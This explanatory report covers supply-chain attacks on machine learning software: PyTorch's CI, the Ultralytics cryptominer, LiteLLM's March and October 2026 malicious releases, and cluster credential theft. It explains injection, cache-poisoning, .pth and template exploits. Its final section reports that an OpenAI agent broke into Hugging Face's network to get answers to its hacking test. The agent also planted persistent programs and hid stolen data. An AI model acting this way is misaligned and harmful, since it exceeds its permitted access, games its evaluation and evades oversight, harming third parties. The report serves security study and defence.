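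SecurityWeek reported that the researchers wanted broad access so that PyTorch would take the problem seriously. Their clearest evidence that it was serious is the release pages, where an intruder could have added a malicious file with instructions to download it. The researchers had not shown that they could infect everyone who installed PyTorch with pip, because they did not know which downloads came from the Amazon storage and did not report having a key to PyPI.

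They also believed they could add code to PyTorch's main branch by using one bot to propose a change and another to approve it. A talk abstract published by Praetorian, the security company where Khan worked, says they "could" do this. They had inferred it from the bots' earlier activity and never tried it.

### PyTorch's response

Stawinski and Khan reported the weakness to Meta's bug bounty programme on 9 August 2023. Meta told them on 16 October that it considered the problem mitigated, and they disagreed the same day. In December, Meta paid them $5,000, plus 10 per cent for the delay. They published their account in January 2024. The project had already had a warning earlier in 2023, when another researcher, Marcus Young, ran code on a PyTorch machine and received $10,000.

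PyTorch later wrote down its rules in *Document CI/CD security philosophy*. Non-members now need approval before their workflows run. Some test machines still persist between jobs, but PyTorch builds its releases only on single-use machines. It keeps the keys for uploading releases out of GitHub's secret storage, so someone has to complete each release by hand. The rules also forbid putting compiled files on GitHub's release pages, because anyone with write access can overwrite them.

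These rules would have blocked the main routes the researchers demonstrated. PyTorch still has to judge whom to trust, because it readily gives regular contributors write access to reduce the number of approvals needed. These contributors can run code on the shared test machines, but only administrators and a merge bot, which checks that the right people have reviewed a change, can merge changes into the main or release branches.

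### How a branch name became a command

Ultralytics makes the YOLO family of image recognition models. Its Python package has been downloaded from PyPI about 68 million times, according to *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (Woodruff, 2025). William Woodruff, an engineer who had worked on PyPI's security features, also led the public investigation of the attack.

One of the project's workflows ran on the pull_request_target event and reformatted contributed code. It called a shared component that inserted the contributor's branch name into a command. A branch is a named line of work in Git, and contributors can choose almost any name for it.

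GitHub fills in the name before the shell, the program that carries out commands, reads the line. The shell can't tell which part came from the project and which from the stranger. GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* illustrates this with a workflow that only prints the branch name:

| Branch name | Line that the shell receives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| fix-typo | `echo "fix-typo"` | The shell prints the name |
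| $(id) | `echo "$(id)"` | The shell runs a program called id and prints its answer |

Putting quotation marks around the name does not solve the problem, because the shell still runs the command in the example, and a stranger can include a quotation mark in the name to end the quoted text early.

On 4 December 2024, GitHub user openimbot opened two draft pull requests whose branch names made the shell download and run a script. The script searched the runner's memory for tokens and sent them to an outside address. The attacker later deleted the script, but GitGuardian had a copy in its archive. The script matched a demonstration that Khan had published that May.

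Ultralytics had already fixed a similar flaw in the shared component on 14 August 2024, the same day Khan reported it. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, an update brought the flaw back ten days later. The August advisory, available as Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub Actions Script Injection in `ultralytics/actions`*, had described an attack through "a crafted branch name".

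### A clean repository and a tampered package

One of the stolen tokens gave access to the build cache, where workflows keep downloaded packages so that later jobs can reuse them. Khan (2024) had shown in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* that an intruder in one workflow could plant files in the cache to reach another workflow. At Ultralytics, the release workflow fetched the project's real source code and then restored the planted files, which ran during the build and added the miner to the package.

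PyPA's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the official Python advisory, confirms that the miner was only in the files on PyPI. A reviewer could have read every line of the package's source on GitHub without finding it.

The attack did leave a trace in the workflow file. The file had allowed only the account of Glenn Jocher, the company's chief executive, to start a release. The project's bot account removed that check and started the release of version 8.3.41. Woodruff thinks the attacker was controlling the bot with another stolen token.

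Four versions carried the miner, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The times below, from Snyk's timeline, are in UTC.

| Version | Published | Time on PyPI | How the attacker got it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | About 12 hours | Tampered build cache |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 1 hour | Tampered build cache |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | About 8 hours | Old PyPI token |
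| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | About 8 hours | Old PyPI token |

PyPA's advisory also lists 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, probably because it marks every version from 8.3.41 until the fix in 8.3.47. PyPI does not list them as affected, and Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) treat them as clean in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*.

When a program created a YOLO model, the miner started using the victim's processor to earn Monero, a cryptocurrency. Within three hours of the first release, a user of Google Colab, a hosted notebook service, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. By the next morning, others had seen their processors running at full load and found that the package on PyPI differed from the source on GitHub.

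Jocher then started the release of 8.3.42 himself. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* calls it a "mitigation" release, but it also contained the miner, presumably because the cache still held the attacker's files. Users who updated promptly to remove the malware could have reinstalled it.

People who had never chosen to install Ultralytics could also receive the miner. ComfyUI, a program for generating images, does not need the package, but some of its popular add-ons do. ComfyUI's developers found that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 downloaded the miner only on Linux and macOS, and suspected that the attacker was targeting servers. PyPI gave no count of infected machines.

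### The token that still worked

In TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*, Jocher attributes the first two malicious releases to the deployment workflow. Ultralytics stopped automatic releases, blocked the openimbot account and released 8.3.43 as the fix. About 36 hours after the second malicious release was removed from PyPI, the attacker uploaded 8.3.45 there directly, without using the project's build system.

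Ultralytics normally used trusted publishing, which relies on short-lived credentials. But it had left an older PyPI token, perhaps from before it adopted trusted publishing, where its workflows could read it. PyPI still accepted the token, although Ultralytics no longer needed it.

It is not certain when the attacker took the token. Woodruff lists it among the secrets stolen through the pull requests, but *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* says the pull requests could not reach the publishing credentials directly. The attacker could also have used the bot account to get it later. Either way, Ultralytics could have prevented the releases of 7 December by revoking the token on the 5th. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that Khan wrote in the project's discussion that he was "shocked" Ultralytics had not replaced every secret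 immediately.

### What the signed records revealed

PyPI had introduced attestations a month before the attack. These are signed records that link a package file to the repository, workflow and commit that produced it. Ultralytics published them automatically with its releases.

Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations, so investigators could rule out an upload with a stolen PyPI token and look for the malicious code in the source or the build. The source was clean, so the code must have entered during the build, and the signed timestamps helped them confirm that the attacker had tampered with the cache. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and matched nothing in the repository, so investigators concluded that the attacker had uploaded them with a PyPI token.

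In his security advisory, Jocher called the attack sophisticated and said it had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff replied that the signing had worked and that the attacker had used a ready-made script against a kind of weakness that had been public since at least 2021. His account fits the evidence better. The attestations correctly identified Ultralytics' build system as the origin of the files, but the attacker had corrupted what that system built.

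Users would have had trouble spotting this from the records because, as Khan notes, they can look up the workflow that built a package but cannot inspect its cache. The missing attestations on the later versions were an easier warning to check, but PyPI expected attestations to protect users only once installation tools began comparing a release's record with the expected one. A tool could not simply reject every package without an attestation, because only about 9 per cent of the 360 most downloaded packages then had one for their latest release.

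### A demonstration and an attack

Stawinski and Khan relied on machines that kept running between jobs. The Ultralytics attacker did not need such machines because the cache carried files from one job to another. PyTorch's later rules address both routes by requiring release builds to run on a new machine without a shared cache, which makes the builds slower.

The real attack on Ultralytics was in some ways easier than the PyTorch demonstration. The researchers had to become contributors and wait for a useful token, whereas openimbot's pull requests started a privileged workflow at once. The researchers reached far more repositories but made only harmless changes. Their work also helped the attacker, who got a working script from Khan's published demonstration. But keeping the script private would not have removed the underlying flaw, which Ultralytics had been told about months earlier.

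GitHub has since made the `pull_request_target` event harder to misuse. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), workflows started by this event now always come from the project's default branch, so an outsider can no longer trigger an outdated, vulnerable copy on another branch. In June 2026, GitHub released a version of its standard tool for fetching code that blocks common unsafe ways of fetching an outsider's code in these workflows. A branch name can still run as a command if a workflow inserts it into one, because this does not require fetching any code. JFrog's *pull_request_target Exploitation* describes the same mistake in another machine learning project, Xorbits Inference, whose workflow held a PyPI password, a Docker Hub password and a token with full access to the repository.

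## LiteLLM's two malicious releases in 2026

A program that uses several companies' language models normally needs a separate key and separate code for each company. LiteLLM, an open-source Python package, lets the program call more than 100 model services in one common format. Teams can also run it as a gateway, a shared server that forwards their requests to the model companies and tracks the cost. The gateway stores the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock and other services in its database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), an article on the Korean PyTorch forum, points out that someone who breaks into the gateway can get all the keys at once.

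An attacker who compromises LiteLLM can also reach many machines. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month. Many of its users never chose it, because other packages install it as a dependency. The security company SOCRadar lists several packages that can install it, including two that machine learning researchers use: MLflow, an experiment tracker, and DSPy, a library for building programs around language models.

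Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March 2026 and again on 21 October. In March they uploaded the files to PyPI with a stolen token. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process, and in October an attacker took control of the new process and published the malware through it.

### From a security scanner to a PyPI token

The March attack started in another project. Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM's build system ran it as a safety check. The attack moved from one project to the other in four steps:

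1. About three weeks before the first malicious release, someone stole an access token from Trivy's GitHub repository. According to the internet company Akamai, the thief exploited a misconfigured workflow that ran on the pull_request_target event, the same event that the Ultralytics attacker had used.
2. On 19 March, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.
3. LiteLLM's build system ran the malicious scanner, which could read the secrets stored there. One of them was the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.
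4. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards.

The attackers also altered trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions. Workflows often request such a component by its tag, a label such as v1.2 that points to one commit. Anyone who can write to the repository can move a tag to a different commit, and the attackers moved almost all of trivy-action's tags to their own code. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they moved 75 of 76 tags, while The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports 76 of 77. LiteLLM ran its builds on CircleCI instead of GitHub Actions, so it probably received the malicious scanner itself rather than the altered component.

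PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the token leaked through Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) was more cautious because the company was still investigating, and the company also suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* describes a different route, through a maintainer's GitHub account and the project's build system. That fits less well with LiteLLM's findings that the uploads had bypassed its build workflows and that the code on GitHub was clean. The attackers may have taken over the GitHub account too, but they did not need it to upload a package.

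Researchers attribute the whole campaign to a hacking group called TeamPCP, which used credentials from one victim to attack the next. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), after attacking Trivy, the group spread a worm through npm and tampered with KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx. The group then compromised LiteLLM on 24 March and, three days later, published two malicious versions of telnyx, the Python package of a communications company.

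### Code that runs whenever Python starts

The two LiteLLM versions contained the same kind of malware but started it differently. In 1.82.7, the attackers hid it in the gateway's code, and it ran when a program imported the gateway. Someone who used LiteLLM only as a library might never have triggered it. Version 1.82.8 kept the hidden code and added a file, litellm_init.pth, that ran every time Python started on a machine with the package installed (HiddenLayer, *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

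Python keeps installed packages in a folder called site-packages. Each time it starts, it looks in that folder for files ending in .pth and goes through them line by line. These files mainly tell Python where else to look for packages, but they may also contain code. The names in this example are invented:

| Line in a .pth file | What Python does when it starts |
|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shared_tools` | Adds the folder to the places it searches for packages |
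| `import labtools_setup` | Runs the line as code |

Packages use lines of the second kind for small set-up jobs, and the attackers used one to start their malware. A researcher could have installed an evaluation tool that depended on LiteLLM, then triggered the malware a day later by running a script that only sorted images.

This also makes it harder to find out who was affected. Searching a project's code for "import litellm" would not identify the victims of 1.82.8, because starting Python in an environment that contained the package was enough to be affected.

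### The fault that exposed the malware

A bug turned the malware in 1.82.8 into a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. The malware did its work in a separate Python process, and starting that process made Python read litellm_init.pth again. This launched the malware again, which started another process, and so on until the computer ran out of memory.

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon found the malicious code. His machine stopped responding shortly after Python started. He traced the problem to the newly installed LiteLLM package and found the .pth file, 34,628 bytes long and encoded twice to disguise its contents. He published his findings, and within an hour people were discussing them on Reddit and Hacker News.

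Users sent PyPI 13 reports through a malware-reporting button. PyPI then quarantined the project, which blocks downloads while staff investigate.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious versions were available.

| Source | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | From 10:39 UTC until the quarantine | About 40 minutes |
| PyPI | From upload until the quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
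| NHS England, as reported by The CyberSec Guru | From 10:39 to 13:38 UTC | 2 hours 59 minutes |

*Security Townhall Updates*, which LiteLLM's leaders Dholakia and Jaff published after a public meeting about the attack, repeats the 40-minute figure and puts the final deletion of the packages at 16:00 UTC. PyPI's longer figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine itself and reports that the first warning arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If the packages had been available for only 40 minutes, PyPI would have quarantined them before anyone reported them.

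The download count also supports the longer period. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. At that rate, installs of all versions would have totalled only 60,000 to 80,000 in 40 minutes. The 40-minute period could be right only if downloads were far above average that morning.

At the same rate, LiteLLM would have had roughly 230,000 to 300,000 installs in 2 hours 32 minutes. The malicious versions would then account for 40 to 50 per cent of installs, and PyPI concludes that about this share had no pinned version and took the newest release. The percentage is approximate because the calculation assumes that Tuesday morning was an average time of the week.

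The number of infected machines was probably well below 119,000, because build systems often download the same package many times a day and some copies may never have run. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their version, so its advice did not depend on the 40-minute figure.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March attack. The image pinned its dependencies and did not take the new package from PyPI.

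### What TeamPCP collected

The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, and cloud credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also took access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster. It encrypted the data and sent it to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

In August 2026, security companies published the first estimates of how many organisations were affected, after analysing an archive of material that TeamPCP had apparently stolen.

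| Company | What it counted | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | About 434,000 files | More than 2,500 |
| Hudson Rock | 433,909 files, including 118,829 sets of data from build machines | 2,488 company domains |
| StepSecurity | 78,330 secrets | 2,186 |

The first two rows come from The CyberSec Guru, and the third from the security company Corgea (2026). CloudSEK's and Hudson Rock's file counts are so close that the two companies probably studied the same archive, so neither total independently confirms the other.

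eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that credentials from 2,500 organisations may have been exposed, though its headline states this as fact. Both the article and the headline attribute too much of the exposure to LiteLLM, because SOCRadar traces the data to five days of collection that began with Trivy on 19 March, and the LiteLLM packages appeared only on the last day. Many of the organisations may have run the malicious Trivy scanner and never installed LiteLLM.

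Some reports also wrongly described the 434,000 files as 434,000 build systems. One organisation can run thousands of builds, and one build can produce several files.

The archive is good evidence that TeamPCP collected secrets from many organisations, but it does not prove that anyone later used them to break in. The names of several large companies appear in the data, but an email address or a package name can link a file to the wrong company. The CyberSec Guru therefore warns against treating these names as a list of victims. A company missing from the data may still have lost secrets, since the archive may be incomplete.

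Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI laboratories, reported a breach connected with the March attack. A company's confirmation is much stronger evidence of a breach than its name in a stolen archive, but it does not verify criminals' claims about what they took. Groups that sell stolen data or demand a ransom for it have an incentive to exaggerate.

In July, the FBI warned that secrets stolen by TeamPCP could still work long after a victim had removed the malicious package. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late October, Australian police had charged two men who they allege belonged to the group.

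### The release process LiteLLM built after March

After the attack, LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Google's Mandiant to help investigate. LiteLLM also compared its releases back to version 1.78.0 with the source code on GitHub and found no other altered releases.

On 30 March, LiteLLM announced a new build system and used it to release version 1.83.0. The system separated releases from other work and ran jobs in isolated environments. LiteLLM also wanted to limit what each package could reach and keep fewer secrets in environment variables. Both measures would address the mistake that had let a scanner read a publishing token. The project also adopted trusted publishing, so its build system no longer held a long-lived PyPI token that a thief could steal.

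These changes closed the route that TeamPCP had used. But trusted publishing accepts any upload from the named GitHub workflow, so the safety of every release now depended on who controlled LiteLLM's GitHub account.

### How a key from May opened the GitHub account

LiteLLM also makes the Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents that write code and propose changes on GitHub. On 27 May 2026, someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository, lite-harness. The file contained the master key to a copy of the platform that LiteLLM was using.

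The company quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and noted that the exposed keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key. This account comes from LiteLLM's own investigation, which Wang (2026) published in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* two days after the October attack. The post links to the file in the overwritten commit, so the old version was apparently still available on GitHub almost five months later.

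The master key still worked on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, when an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token. The token came from the GitHub command-line tool and belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so the attacker could now read and change every repository. LiteLLM had given the platform this token so that it could propose changes, but a token for a separate account with access to a few repositories would have been enough.

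GitHub often asks owners to confirm their identity again before making a sensitive change. The stolen token avoided this check because the owner had already completed the second login step when GitHub issued the token.

The attacker then added commits to temporary branches of two repositories. The commits started workflows that sent the build system's secrets, including two engineers' GitHub tokens, to an outside address. The attacker also took tokens for other internal systems and looked mainly for keys to model services.

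The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) gives most of these times, all in UTC:

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | The master key appears in a public repository |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key and takes the owner's GitHub token |
| 10 October, 22:11 | Workflows start sending out secrets, and the attacker deletes the records minutes later |
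| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker changes the release process |
| 21 October, 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 21 October, 11:46 | Malicious container images appear |
| 21 October, 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release |
| 21 October, 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 21 October, 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
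| 21 October, 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed or replaced the container images |

LiteLLM therefore had 11 days to notice the theft. The security company Socket brought the workflows of 10 October to light only after the release. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) described them on 23 October. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrongly suspected that the GitHub token had come from the logs of one of its own gateways, which was open to the internet. It later corrected this explanation and left the original text online as a record.

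### Why the approval rule did not stop the release

LiteLLM kept its release instructions in a separate repository with strict rules about who could approve a change. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release process fetch its code from somewhere else, but could not get the approval needed to merge it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly.

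The new source was a repository called Berri-AI/litellm. LiteLLM's real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen.

Publishing a release required another approval. Normally an authorised engineer started the release, and a special account approved it from a particular device in LiteLLM's office. An attacker with stolen tokens but no access to the office could not have given that approval. But LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week to release fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens from two.

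Two approvals protect a project only if they come from two people. GitHub could verify that two different accounts had acted, but it could not detect that one person was using both.

Wang points out that even if the rule had not been relaxed, the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. Wang believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens because this left fewer suspicious entries in GitHub's logs. The stricter rule might have forced the attacker to make one more conspicuous change.

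That would probably not have prevented the release. The attacker had already used the owner's token to switch off a repository's protections, and although this was conspicuous, LiteLLM did not respond before the package was published. This happened between 3 and 5 a.m. Pacific time, the time zone LiteLLM uses in its timeline. The company learned of the attack shortly before 6 a.m.

According to the later account, the organisation's owner could override both the rules for changing the release process and the rules for approving a release, so one token was enough to defeat them. LiteLLM had written in its first report that the attacker needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls", but the later account does not support the word "independent". An approval enforced outside GitHub would have been harder to remove.

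### What version 1.107.0 did

The October malware also ran whenever Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) identifies two parts: a .pth file that started a program to steal credentials, and a sitecustomize.py file that opened a backdoor, which let the attacker send further commands to the machine. Python automatically runs a file named sitecustomize.py at startup if it finds one.

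The malware took much the same secrets as the March version, along with several others. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and the model companies' keys in the gateway's database. On a rented cloud machine, the malware also contacted the provider's internal service to request the machine's assigned credentials, which are not stored in a file that a user might think to protect.

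Users had to delete the malicious files by hand before they reinstalled a clean version with pip, because pip is itself a Python program and starting it could run the malware again.

This time, the attacker's release replaced the container images labelled "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", and anyone who started one of these between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC received the malware. The attack did not affect enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry.

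Martin cites an estimate by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads, which, as in March, is not a count of victims. The evidence that someone used the stolen secrets is stronger than for the earlier attack, at least in its first hours. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the release.

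Machluf's warning came 27 minutes after the October upload, while the first report to PyPI in March came after 79 minutes. The March malware contained a fork bomb that crashed computers, which helped McMahon find it. The October reports describe no such fault, so outside researchers can detect an attack on a popular package without one. Even after Machluf's warning, the package stayed on PyPI for another 77 minutes.

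### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM blames the October attack mainly on the key it failed to revoke. It also acknowledges that the token on the Agent Platform had far too much access and belonged to a person instead of a separate service account. The March changes had done little about either problem because they focused on how packages were built and published. The attacker entered through an experimental tool that had no part in publishing but held a token with control over the release process.

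As soon as the company suspected that its GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it trusted. It then assumed that the attacker had all its secrets and began revoking them, including those it had no evidence the attacker had reached. This response was much broader than the one in May, when the company had missed a single key.

LiteLLM had also used a stored key to sign its container images. It replaced that key on 23 October and says it stopped using stored keys for signing in mid-November, which leaves no long-lived signing key to steal. Removing the key would not have stopped the October release, which had a genuine signature because LiteLLM's own system built and signed it.

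On 2 November the company announced changes to how often it releases new versions and a trial of a long-term support version, according to LiteLLM's list of posts. Both may matter for security, because the company had relaxed the approval rule so that it could release more often.

Other measures deal with different risks. Trail of Bits reviewed LiteLLM's code for vulnerabilities under a programme it runs with OpenAI. In November, LiteLLM opened a private registry where customers can get the most serious security fixes before attackers can study them. The review and the registry may make the gateway safer to run, but neither would have revoked the master key or limited the owner's token.

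### The mistralai and Agent Framework packages

On 11 May 2026, the security company Aikido discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, in a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package for using models from the French company Mistral AI. The malware ran when a program imported the package, so people who had installed it but not yet used it could still remove it in time. LiteLLM told its users that they were safe because it sends requests to Mistral directly and does not install the package, but anyone who had added mistralai to the same environment for another purpose still had to act.

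In November, attackers hijacked the package for Microsoft's Agent Framework, which developers use to build AI agents. These agents call language models and act through other services, so the machines that run them often hold keys for both. A malicious release can so collect many of the secrets that made LiteLLM an attractive target, even from developers who have never run a gateway.

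## Credentials taken from clusters: Hugging Face in 2026 and exposed Ray servers

The LiteLLM malware looked for Kubernetes tokens because they can give access to a whole cluster, a group of machines managed together. Intruders have also broken into clusters without using a malicious package. In July 2026, an intruder got into several of Hugging Face's clusters by uploading a dataset. In 2024 and 2025, attackers took over training clusters through Ray, a program for spreading work across many machines, because the owners had left it open to the internet without a password.

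### Why one machine holds several credentials

A cluster credential is a secret that lets its holder act on the cluster, such as by starting programs, reading stored passwords or adding machines. Programs use these credentials more often than people do, and many receive them automatically at startup. An intruder who gets into a container on a Kubernetes cluster may find several kinds of credential.

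| Credential | Where a program gets it | What it can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Service account token | A file that Kubernetes puts in the container | Giving orders to the cluster, within the account's permissions |
| Temporary cloud credentials | The cloud provider's metadata service | Acting in the cloud account as that machine |
| Passwords and keys for other services | Environment variables or the cluster's secret store | Opening databases, code repositories and model hubs |
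| Network key | The same places | Joining the organisation's private network |

The metadata service is an internal address that a rented machine can contact to get its own credentials.

A machine that processes data needs several credentials at once because it has to fetch files from storage, write the results back, update a database and contact other internal services. A training machine holds several for similar reasons. Containers on the same machine share its operating system, so an intruder who gains full control of the machine can usually read the credentials in all of them.

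Some of these credentials expire after about an hour. The short lifetime helps less here than it does with a key left on GitHub, because a program still running on the machine can request a new credential when the old one expires.

### Datasets and models that run code

Loading a dataset or model can run a program, and pickle files are not the only way this happens. Because datasets come in many layouts, Hugging Face's datasets library for years let an author include a Python script that told it how to download and arrange the files. Anyone who loaded the dataset ran the script. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, dropped support for these scripts.

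Some models also need their own code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, contains the code for common designs. If a model has a new design, its author can put the Python code in the model's repository. Transformers runs that code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to True. The option does not check whether the code is safe. Storing the weights in the safer safetensors format doesn't protect against unsafe code either, since the code is in a separate file.

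A flaw called CVE-2026-4372 let an attacker get around this option. Every Transformers model has a file called config.json, which lists settings such as the number of layers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes how a malicious settings file could run code:

1. The attacker publishes a model and adds a field called `_attn_implementation_internal` to its config.json. The field, which is meant for the library's internal use, contains the name of another repository that the attacker controls.
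2. A user loads the model with the standard command.
3. Transformers accepts the field without filtering it, downloads Python code from the second repository and runs it with the user's permissions.

The attack worked even with `trust_remote_code` set to False, according to VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs*, which reports on research Pluto Security published on 4 June 2026. A user who searched the model's repository for Python files could have found none, because the code was elsewhere.

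Version 5.3.0 of Transformers fixed the flaw, and all earlier versions are listed as affected. The US agency CISA recorded no exploitation in the assessment reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-4372 (GCVE-0-2026-4372)*. But old research code may stay vulnerable for a long time. A project that pins Transformers to the version its authors used is safe from a malicious new release, but it keeps the flaw until someone changes the pin.

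### How a dataset opened Hugging Face's network

Model hubs also open strangers' files on their own servers. Hugging Face's safetensors converter did this with models, and another service processes the datasets that users upload. In *Hugging Face Hacked*, Chizhik (2026) argues that anyone who processes outside data this way needs the controls used for a build machine, which also runs other people's code.

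In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face through the dataset service. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agent took from 9 to 13 July. The agent spent roughly two and a half of those days inside the company's network.

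The later reconstruction corrects the first disclosure, which described two ways of running code on a processing worker. The first of the two only read files. It relied on HDF5, a format for large datasets in which a file can point to raw data stored elsewhere. The agent uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on the worker, and the service returned their contents as if they were ordinary data. This gave the agent the processing program's source code and the worker's environment variables, which contained secrets and tokens.

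MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* explains that the agent learned from the source code where to look for a second weakness. The program used Jinja2, a tool that fills in templates, and processed one field of a dataset's settings as a template instead of handling it as plain text, as it should have. Jinja2 templates can contain instructions, so the agent put some in that field and ran Python code on the worker. In the Ultralytics attack, the shell had similarly run a branch name as a command.

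The security company Elastic notes that the agent had earlier tried to make the dataset service fetch credentials from the cloud metadata service. This failed because the loader accepted only approved web addresses. Once the agent could run its own code on the worker, it could contact the metadata service directly. According to ZenML, which makes tools for machine learning pipelines, the agent used the temporary Amazon credentials it got there to pose as machines in the cluster.

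### From one worker to several clusters

According to Tailscale, whose software Hugging Face used for its private network, the agent then gained full control of a cluster machine and read a secret store holding 136 keys. Several of the credentials it found during the intrusion allowed far more access than processing datasets required.

| Credential | What the agent did with it |
|---|---|
| Permission to start highly privileged programs | Started them on 11 servers, set up to return if someone deleted them |
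| Reusable Tailscale key | Registered devices on the private network 181 times |
| Shared credential of an internal connection service | Gained administrative control of several clusters |
| Fixed database password | Read an internal operational database |
| Temporary tokens for the source code service | Gained read and write access to a few internal repositories |

The intrusion probably spread mainly because of the shared credential. The connection service used it for several clusters, so the agent did not have to break into each one separately.

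The Tailscale key was meant to add automated test machines to the network. It worked as designed, and Tailscale reports no flaw in its software. But because the key was reusable, the agent could register again under a new name and address whenever it needed to. A single-use key would have admitted at most one device.

The agent tried twice to enter the main production database but failed because the database accepted connections only from approved network addresses. It also proposed a change to an internal repository, apparently so that the build system would run it and reveal more credentials. The same approach had worked against PyTorch and Ultralytics, but Hugging Face's controls stopped the build from running the agent's code.

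### What the agent accessed and what Hugging Face found untouched

Hugging Face concluded that five datasets were the only customer content the agent accessed. An early version of the reconstruction, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, described their contents as solutions to two sets of hacking exercises. A revised version, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), states only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection with the exercises. The agent also read operational records of searches on the dataset server.

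On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability, while looking for the test's answers. It wrote that the models had taken the answers from Hugging Face's production database, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's later finding that the intruders did not get into the main production database.

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The evidence for the packages is fairly strong because the company inspected every repository that the agent's tokens could reach and compared its published software with the expected versions.

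The evidence about what left the network is weaker. Hugging Face's network records showed no sign that the agent had removed a large amount of data from the internal database. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that a smaller amount may still have left, and all 136 keys would probably fit in a file smaller than a photograph. The agent also split, compressed and encoded its stolen material and hid some of it in datasets on Hugging Face's own site, so an ordinary text search of the logs found only a fraction of the exposed credentials.

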